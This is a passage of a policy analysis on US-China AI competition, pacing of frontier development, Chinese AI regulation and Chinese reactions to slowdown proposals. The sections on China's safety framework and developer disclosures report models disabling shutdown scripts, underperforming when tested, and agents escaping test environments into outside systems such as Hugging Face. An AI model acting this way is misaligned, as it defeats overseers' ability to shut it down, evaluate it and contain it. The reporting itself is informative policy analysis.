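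### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The second figure starts from a calculation by IFP. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if capabilities grow with compute as they have in the past. Based on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1, IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

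ChinaTalk puts the total benefit from drafting a little higher, because distillation is only part of it. For instance, a developer that waits a few months might pay a tenth of the original price for training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute removes 3.25 months of that advantage. A cap that halved American compute would leave a lead of about 3.25 months if distillation were still worth 6.5 months to China, or nearly five months if distillation still closed half of the gap. This fits ChinaTalk's judgement that limits on compute or automated research would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Release delays would not set back this progress.

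Recent events give some support to the idea that Chinese progress depends on access to American models. In November 2026 Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) missed the planned release of its next flagship model. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributed this partly to improved American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot, however, has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. mtslive's *America First* credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies now use, though it also expects pacing in the United States to slow open models elsewhere.

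Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mainly helps with post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and so with intermediate releases. He says the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models depend on compute. An American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy but would not take away their chips, so China would probably slow down somewhat, but by less than the United States.

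Efforts to stop distillation complicate this. Anthropic says its safeguards seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Both figures come from companies that sell the models being copied, and Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk says coding is especially hard to protect, because a model's edits and commands remain visible and distillers can check the results by running tests.

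If the safeguards do work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but China's progress would also depend less on America's, so a later American slowdown would slow China less. People who argue for pacing therefore can't count in full both the longer lead and the slowing effect on China.

### The American advantage in compute

The American lead in models may matter less than the lead in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. His version of pacing could cap the compute companies use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI.

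A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since researchers can't use extra chips with full efficiency. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On these figures, an American developer could match its Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and would have more than 40 per cent of its chips left for safety, security and customers.

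Parrack also argues that the United States could do well with models no better than China's, because it could run far more of them. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each country uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The ratio falls to 14 if four American companies each use half a unit for research.

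Parrack thinks developers might even lose no time by pacing their work, because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, pauses after its agents escaped their test environments, and a cancelled release. Slower work could well prevent some of these losses, but the incidents don't show how many. Parrack also wants to use the time to protect American developers against spies.

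One of the three ways Parrack considers that the case could fail is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. His own figures make this a serious possibility, because four equal Chinese developers working together would have slightly more compute than one American leader with 3.5 times as much as each. American companies could respond by cooperating, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

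Export controls might also fail. Alexander cites an IFP calculation in which large chip sales to China reduce the American compute advantage to about two to one. If individual companies' advantage shrank in proportion, a leading American developer would have less compute than its Chinese counterpart, and the argument that the United States could slow down without losing its lead would no longer hold.

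The United States could still lose its lead by accident. Public measures would reveal this late, because they include a Chinese model only after its release. A government that planned to use up most of the lead would need better information about unreleased Chinese models than any public index provides.

Parrack's figure for individual companies also raises a doubt about the ChinaTalk estimate. By IFP's relationship between compute and time, a compute advantage of 3.5 to one gives a lead of only about six months, compared with 13 months for 16 to one. If the smaller ratio applies, compute alone explains almost all of the observed lead, and China may gain much less from following American work than ChinaTalk estimates. Which ratio applies depends on how evenly each country's compute is spread among its developers and how much of it they use for training.

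### A slowdown in numbers

Suppose the United States is 6.5 months ahead of China and halves its speed for 12 months, so it makes six months of normal progress. If China continues at its usual pace, it makes 12 months of progress, and the lead falls to 0.5 months. If China slows by half as much as the United States, it runs at three-quarters speed and makes nine months of progress, and the lead falls to 3.5 months.

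The result depends about as much on the starting lead. The table repeats the calculation for leads of four months, the smallest gap Epoch has recorded, and nine months, Epoch's average plus ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models.

| Lead at the start | China doesn't slow | China slows half as much | China slows equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.5 months | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
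| 9 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |

China overtakes the United States within the year only in the worst of these cases. The example assumes that both countries would otherwise progress at the same constant rate. But Chinese developers would have less to learn from American models as the gap closed, so their progress might slow. Recursive self-improvement, on the other hand, could make the same gap in months matter much more.

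Halving research speed is also a severe limit. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, a developer would have to give up about three-quarters of its research compute to slow down by half.

### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's claim that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down assumes that Chinese projects continue at full speed. If China slows down by a fraction r of the American slowdown, the United States can give up L/(1 − r) months of progress before it loses a lead of L months. With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States can give up 6.5 months if China doesn't slow down at all and 13 months if China slows down half as much as the United States does.

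Amodei also writes in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time to make AI safer. If the United States had a 6.5-month lead and slowed down by one year, China would have to slow down by at least 5.5 months, or 46 per cent as much, for the United States not to fall behind. For a two-year slowdown, the figure would be 17.5 months, or 73 per cent. Amodei is therefore asking for more time than the current lead would give if China did not slow down, which explains why he also wants to widen the lead and seek cooperation with Beijing.

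In these calculations, the lead can fall to zero, which few people in Washington would accept. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's claim and objects that nobody says how much of a lead the United States needs to keep. People she met in Washington told her the country should get further ahead so it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always that a larger lead would be better.

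The missing number, how large a lead the United States insists on keeping, makes a large difference. If it insists on three months, a 6.5-month lead leaves it 3.5 months of progress to give up, or seven if China slows by half as much as the United States does. If it insists on a year, it can't slow down at all unless China does too, and the claim about overtaking becomes, in practice, a requirement that safety rules be acceptable to China.

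Qian thinks fear keeps the number vague. When benchmarks show China behind, people point to its engineers, electricity or data. She considers these arguments weak and thinks none of these supposed strengths would let China pull ahead at the frontier during a slowdown. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Developers in both countries train on much the same internet data, and only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese.

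A better reason to want some margin is that nobody knows the size of the lead very precisely. Epoch's range of four to 14 months is wide enough that a careful government might keep several months in reserve. But people can debate and revise the size of a reserve for measurement error. If the margin has no set size, Qian warns, the need to get further ahead first becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

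The AI Futures Project objects to relying on the lead for the opposite reason. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. An agreement with China is then probably necessary, however much of its lead Washington decides to keep. This conclusion depends on a judgement about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe, which better measurements of the lead can't settle. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks a year or two would help a great deal.

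Lifland's conclusion resembles the acceptability requirement, but he would have the United States pause before negotiating, partly to show Beijing that it was serious. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

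## China's own AI rules and their effect on its companies

Most estimates of how much a safety rule would burden companies are forecasts. China provides some evidence from practice, because its companies have worked under national AI regulations since 2022 and are still America's closest competitors.

### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

China's first major binding rules on algorithms, issued at the end of 2021, cover the software that chooses which news, videos and products people see. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose automated news feeds weakened the party's influence over what people read. Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations" and adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to suit government priorities. During drafting, officials added protections for workers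 whose schedules are set by algorithms, limits on price discrimination, and a right to turn recommendations off.

The rules also created the algorithm registry, a government database. Developers whose algorithms could sway public opinion must report how they train and use them, including the datasets involved, and must assess the security of their own systems.

The government then finished rules on "deep synthesis" in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tencent popularised the term as a milder name for deepfakes, and it covers text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters. Providers must register their algorithms, have users sign up under their real names, and label anything that might mislead the public.

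Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that these two sets of rules had some practical effects, such as the off switch for recommendations, but that many provisions, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The rules mattered more as training for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose officials learned what information to ask companies for and which interventions were technically possible.

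In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation for chatbots and other generative AI. It would have required companies to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could do. Chinese scholars published proposals for softer wording, and Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final measures, published that July, adopted many of the suggestions.

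### How a model gets approved

The 2023 measures apply to models that the Chinese public can use. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, considers them by far the most important of China's AI rules. Together with his earlier account of the registry, his description gives roughly this path to release:

1. The company registers the model with the government and explains how it trained it.
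2. It screens the training data for forbidden material.
3. It asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct".
4. It waits for regulators to approve the model and then releases it.

A model that answered 3,000 questions could get 300 wrong and still pass. That pass mark makes sense if the aim is to keep forbidden content rare. It would be far too low where one failure could cause a disaster, since a model that helped one in ten people who asked for a biological weapon would pass. The exam also scores a model's answers, not its abilities. A model could refuse every sensitive request and still be able to break into a computer network.

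It is hard to tell how strictly officials apply the rules. *Local detours on a narrow path* quotes a 2025 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, that describes enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry as "selective and uneven", with campaigns that follow party or state mandates. Sheehan is more positive and thinks years of meetings with companies have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". Both descriptions could be accurate if registration has become routine while punishment still depends on politics.

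### Labels, companions and agents

Since about 2024 the government's AI rules have covered more than censorship. Sheehan lists mandatory labels on AI-generated content, protection of users from psychological harm, and measures on jobs lost to AI. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents as the date approached (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Chinese rules can evidently still lead large companies to withdraw products.

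AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, usually by operating other software. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a document on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to treat them as more than an application of language models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document also names "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

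Press reports describe these provisions as requirements, but Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* calls the text a policy document, so it probably has less legal force than the 2023 measures. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, so a binding version may follow. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first such standard.

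### What the rules protect

China's binding rules mainly protect social stability and the party's control of information, and increasingly users and workers. None of the rules Sheehan describes targets weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the dangers that most worry Western safety researchers. A filter for forbidden content may incidentally stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, but it doesn't test whether the model gives real help to someone building a weapon.

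Translation can hide this difference. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an "AI safety" document may be largely about political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. That argument fits the binding rules, but Chinese guidance covers much more of what Western researchers mean by safety.

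### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most important guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes under the direction of the CAC. In the 2024 first version, the committee said it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the 2025 version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

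TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. It reports that some dangers that had been hypothetical have now occurred. The committee describes models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee names no company, but the last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

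The preface states that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, with models optimising and recursively improving themselves. The committee wants people to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

On cyber risk, it describes three problems:

- People with little skill can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language.
- Defences that rely on fixed rules and known examples of attacks may fail against automated attackers that adapt.
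- An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system that stands in its way.

The section on agents deals with stolen or excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, tampered tools and corrupted memory. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs. It also recommends that a person approve high-risk actions and that operators withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to how an organisation manages its staff. These are practical precautions against a misbehaving agent, and many would be just as useful against an outside attacker.

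The framework also acknowledges that users can remove or bypass the safeguards of the open-weight models that many Chinese companies publish. This limits what approval before release can achieve, because a model that passes the government's exam may behave differently after someone alters it.

TC260's document includes some things that Washington would not count as AI safety. It calls innovation the first priority and lists export controls among the security risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An American negotiator who proposed talks on "AI safety" could therefore find that China's list of risks includes chip controls.

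The framework is guidance, not mandatory law, according to CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on the programme that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies that follow it may win customers' trust. OhmyNews describes a system in which such frameworks lead to national standards and then to rules for particular industries. A Chinese company thus has some reason to comply early, but the framework does not oblige it to delay a dangerous model.

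### What Chinese developers disclose

Much of the public evidence about dangerous behaviour in Chinese models comes from outsiders. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a cybersecurity test environment in August 2026. The Straits Times says the environment belonged to the British AI Security Institute, while The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) attributes the finding to US-based Frontier Security. Neither account credits Moonshot with finding the problem.

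DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper that warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times. Outsiders would learn more from test results than from a general warning, but DeepSeek had reported no results for the hacking challenges that CAISI used to test V4 Pro.

Concordia AI monitors 47 frontier models from around the world. In July 2026 it warned that such models could find software flaws by themselves and might carry out attacks, and that AI was beginning to improve itself recursively, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路*. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates.

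Some Chinese executives doubt that their models are advanced enough to raise these problems. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips and would profit from faster development. His explanation is plausible for abilities that appear only in the strongest models, but the Kimi K3 incident suggests that models some months behind the strongest can still escape their test environments.

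Chinese companies are also relaxed about self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, some of the companies that TC260 is meant to guide don't yet take the danger it warns about very seriously.

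### Did regulation hold Chinese companies back?

In a June 2026 piece about an American executive order on voluntary testing, Sheehan uses China's record to answer Americans who oppose AI rules because of competition with China. He argues that China had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years and largely caught up with the United States in AI over the same period.

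He acknowledges that the rules delayed approvals early on and led some companies to move from generative AI to industrial applications. When the 2023 measures took effect, China's best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Yet by early 2025 DeepSeek had a model good enough that American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

Sheehan thinks capital, research talent and compute matter far more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused the recovery. China has many top researchers and several large technology companies. But he also credits the way China regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". Regulators issue narrow rules quickly, reuse tools such as the registry, and leave many details to technical standards that companies help to write.

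Nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without the rules. They might have caught up sooner, and some of the companies that left generative AI might have succeeded. "Largely caught up" also fits early 2025 better than 2026. Sheehan himself says American companies have since regained some of their advantage.

He and Singer also find that Beijing tightens control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind, which further complicates his argument. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders were willing to give up some control to close the gap, and the April 2023 draft became the milder July measures. Chinese officials seem to have shared the American fear that heavy regulation would hurt domestic companies, at least while China was behind. Chinese companies caught up under the softened rules, so their progress can't show that the original draft would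 have been harmless.

The Chinese rules also delay the release of a model rather than research on its successor. China's experience is therefore fairly good evidence about the effects of American rules on registration, reporting and testing before release. It offers almost no evidence about the effects of a cap on compute or a required wait before a new model can be used for AI research, because China has tried neither.

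Chinese companies also had some protection from the commercial cost of waiting. Singer and Sheehan note that regulation and censorship had long shielded them from major Western competitors in China. A Chinese chatbot released three months late competed with products from other Chinese companies under the same rules, whereas an American company sells in many countries where Chinese models are available.

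Sheehan's article also leaves out an advantage of being behind, which is that Chinese companies could keep learning from American work while they waited for approval. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that this saves China more time than its companies lost in 2023, so it could have hidden the delay's whole effect. American companies are ahead, so they would have much less to copy while they waited.

These objections leave Sheehan with a narrower but still useful conclusion, that a country can require extensive testing before release and remain competitive in AI. He also says that the American proposals under serious consideration would burden companies far less than China's rules do. Someone worried only about competition therefore has little reason to wait for Beijing to act before supporting those proposals. Someone who wants the acceptability requirement to make Chinese models safer has a better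 reason to ask for more, because testing a model on political content doesn't show whether it can escape or carry out an attack.

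## What China has said about international limits on AI

Premise 3 of the China argument is that Beijing would refuse any limit the United States proposed. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars have said quite different things about limits on AI, and much of their hostility is toward the people who propose the limits.

### The reaction to Amodei's first essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). "Fearmongering" loosely translates a phrase that Taiwan's United Daily News prints as 散播各種威脅敘事, which means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives".

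Guo was answering a Reuters reporter who had asked about both the calls for a slowdown and the idea that a Chinese advantage in AI could be a national security risk. The phrase "threat narratives" fits the second much better, and his reported answer does not reject a slowdown itself.

The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, had been harsher the day before. Its commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking aim at Chinese AI") called the essay a "Cold War script" (冷战剧本). The newspaper objected mainly to the order of Amodei's steps. It said America would first "grab China by the throat" (卡脖子) by cutting off chips, stopping distillation and guarding model weights, and would discuss a joint slowdown only once it was further ahead.

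Yet the newspaper accepted that AI had brought a danger of losing control and called this a problem for all humanity. It argued that pacing loses its meaning if it leaves out China, one of the world's largest suppliers of AI. Americans who oppose acting alone make much the same argument.

Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, believes Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risks. But in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) he wrote that Amodei also wants to make the slowdown a cage (牢笼) for Chinese AI. Hu takes misbehaving agents fairly seriously, and says that nearly all the people he knows who use the AI agent OpenClaw keep it on a separate computer so that it can't steal their bank passwords. His main argument is that geopolitics still matters more than AI, so one has to ask how Washington would use a slowdown.

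Hu also dismissed as nonsense the claim that Chinese open-weight models are more likely to escape control than closed American ones. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, is more concerned about open models than Hu is.

### Scepticism and private interest

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, looks beyond the official reaction to the views of China's technical and policy community. It found that much of this community was sceptical of pacing but did not reject it outright. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

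Sheehan and Zhuang also compare the reaction to Amodei with that to earlier calls for a slowdown. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government made no statement. Officials reacted only when Amodei combined the proposal with an attack on the Communist Party and a request for tighter export controls. This suggests that the attack caused the outburst, but the comparison is imperfect because the essay also attracted far more attention than the earlier statements and appeared less than two weeks before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump.

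The private conversations are weaker evidence than the public record. Sheehan and Zhuang don't say how many people expressed interest in pacing, and people who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation. Still, Chinese experts have reason to be more guarded in public than in private when state media have just called a proposal a Cold War script.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has expressed suspicion of Amodei but supports cooperation. After the essay appeared, she pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Less than two weeks earlier, Tsinghua had posted her article *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), which calls continued dialogue with Washington a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders. She doesn't expect talks to end the rivalry, but thinks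 they could keep it from causing a crisis.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates public concern about frontier AI among China's leading scientists to around 2020, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that a small group was already worried in the late 2010s. Such views are therefore not a recent response to American pressure. Prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and supported an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

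Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has also held unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. By June 2026 the two sides had met 14 times and had each published three reports on AI terminology, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The participants can't commit their governments to anything, but they have done some of the groundwork for official talks.

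### What China proposes

China's official proposals are mostly about access to AI and a say in making the rules. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which had 143 co-sponsors according to China's delegation (2024) to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China followed this with a plan for training, infrastructure, data and safety governance. In 2025 it added a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation.

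Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but that no major Western democracy has joined. Chinese government ministries staff it. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity".

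None of these commitments limits what a frontier developer may build. The organisation might spread safety practices among countries that use AI, but without the United States as a member, it can't settle a limit on frontier AI between the two leading powers.

Xi's speech did mention the larger dangers, calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). An April edition of the same memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would bring on a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development and collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. Both leaders named the risk in public, but neither offered to slow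 down Chinese companies.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has proposed more specifically that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks and common levels of response, without sharing model parameters or core technology. If an American agent escaped and attacked Chinese networks, for example, the United States could use an agreed warning level to tell Beijing how serious the accident was without revealing how the model worked. The terminology reports from Tsinghua and Brookings would be a natural starting point.

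Liu's scheme would help governments handle an accident, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research. It comes from CICIR, which is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, as *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) notes. Researchers at the same institute wrote in 2025 that the United States was pursuing "AI containment" against China. People there evidently think limited cooperation is possible even with a government they believe is trying to contain China, but that doesn't make Liu's proposal government policy.

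### The recurring conditions

No Chinese official has published a list of terms for accepting limits on AI, but the same objections and demands keep coming up. Some would be much harder for Washington to meet than others.

Chinese critics most often object that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says Beijing regards AI as a core part of national sovereignty and sees American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in an advantage, according to a Guardian article relayed by enikos.gr's *Κίνα* (2026).

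This objection applies even to a limit that treats both countries alike, because an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead that Chinese critics object to. If both countries instead agreed to stop at the current American level of capability, China could catch up, eliminating the lead that Amodei wants to keep. It might be a compromise for the United States to slow down somewhat more than China, so that the lead could shrink without disappearing.

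Beijing also objects to chip controls, and did so long before the debate about pacing. In a May 2025 statement that Bishop quotes, the Commerce Ministry said that American "abuse of export controls" broke international law. If Washington presented the controls as part of a safety agreement, China would have to accept the measure it complains about most in order to join.

China opposes the controls, but it has not made ending them a condition for every kind of cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The United States was still restricting chip sales at the time. Beijing may well insist on keeping the two subjects separate.

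Chinese officials also insist on equal standing. In 2025 China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI. Amodei's plan is hard to reconcile with this, because the United States would increase its advantage before negotiating. China could more easily accept a safety test that both governments applied to their own companies, provided American officials didn't write it alone.

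Chinese officials also call for a central role for the United Nations and for developing countries. Ding wanted all countries to discuss the rules within the UN framework. That process is poorly suited to limiting frontier models, because the leading developers are in two countries and most UN members would have nothing to give up. Developing countries mainly want access to the technology, so a general conference might spend most of its time on access. China has been flexible in practice, since it agreed to a bilateral dialogue with Washington and founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

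The last condition, which Liu states most clearly, is that neither side should have to reveal its technical secrets. American companies would surely insist on this too, and Amodei wants better protection for model weights. The condition is easy to meet for incident warnings but would be much harder to meet for a limit on training, because each side would want some proof that the other was complying.

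### A danger that seems distant

Even an agreement that met all these conditions would have to offer Beijing something it wanted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that a slowdown doesn't offer China much. Leading American companies think that recursive self-improvement could soon reach the point where people lose control of the process. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less compute and progress more slowly, so they think this point is still far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. In a slowdown, they would be giving up growth now to prevent something they don't expect for a long time. As in the simple game between two states, a government that doubts the danger has a reason to cheat on an agreement even if inspectors would notice.

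If Chan is right about the role of compute, American chip controls slow Chinese developers down and make the most dangerous stage of AI seem further away to them, which gives Beijing less reason to prepare for it. The controls may therefore give the United States more time to negotiate but make China less interested in an agreement.

Chan's argument is weaker against a limit that takes effect only when AI reaches a dangerous level. If Chinese leaders think that level is far off, agreeing to the limit should require them to give up little for now. But American companies would probably reach that level first, so Beijing would have to trust Washington to stop them, and Washington would have to accept that China could then catch up.

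Some Chinese views have moved closer to American ones. Thompson recalls that several AI experts long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning its government and companies didn't take human-level AI seriously. Xiao now cites public remarks about AGI by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu, both of whom also stress safety evaluation. TC260's warning about "self-accelerating" AI also suggests that not everyone in Beijing considers the danger remote.

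Chan also sees signs of change, especially on cyberattacks and on AI agents that escape control. The head of China's main security agency warned that hostile AI could attack critical infrastructure and pointed to recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration spoke of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American breakouts. Current models already pose both dangers, so Beijing has a reason to want incident warnings and better security. These dangers are a weaker reason to slow the development of new models, particularly for officials who think China's best defence is to catch up.

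The same officials also have other risks to consider. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports on small surveys, more like focus groups, that Matt Sheehan ran among influential people in Chinese AI policy. Respondents ranked the effect on employment sixth of seven risks in 2024 and second in 2026. The groups were too small to represent Chinese opinion, but the change shows how quickly priorities can shift. It also suggests that Beijing might become more cautious about AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

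### Whose motives are in doubt

Wong and Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, think China's governance diplomacy is largely a bid for influence and markets. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), they describe Chinese officials and companies proposing international technical standards, promoting Chinese rules through regional agreements, and selling data centres, models and training along with advice on regulation. In their account, a country that buys all of these may adopt Chinese-style rules because its systems already comply with them. American companies would then have to censor their models, build separate versions or leave that market.

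There is some evidence for each step. China submitted 505 proposals to the two main international standards bodies in 2025, and since 2017 its companies have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. The number of proposals is weak evidence of how many succeeded, and countries buy Chinese equipment for many reasons, including price. But the organisation in Shanghai, which Xi launched two months after the article appeared, fits the account fairly well, because it offers training to developing countries and places no requirements on Chinese developers.

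The argument is less useful for judging whether China would accept a limit on frontier models, because a government can want influence and also fear an AI that escapes human control. The United States also promotes its own companies through diplomacy, and few people would conclude from this that it doesn't care about AI accidents. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to advertise American AI products as the best available and to describe rival systems built from scratch as a waste of resources, according to a Reuters report that Hajdari cites.

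The Chinese charge is that American calls for a slowdown are a form of containment. Amodei's own words are good evidence that he wants to hold China back. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says he wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He says democracies need the lead to give them time for safety. His company, Anthropic, would also profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, as People's Daily Online stresses in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Chinese companies would profit if the chip controls ended, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute.

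Some Chinese commentators take the charge of containment further than the evidence allows. Experts told the Global Times that American technology companies that want to slow down and officials who refuse to do so are both trying to contain China. If both positions count as containment, no American policy on the speed of AI could count against the charge. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, also said that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants only the others to do so. Anthropic has since postponed a training run, which is evidence against his claim, although the delay probably had little effect on its progress.

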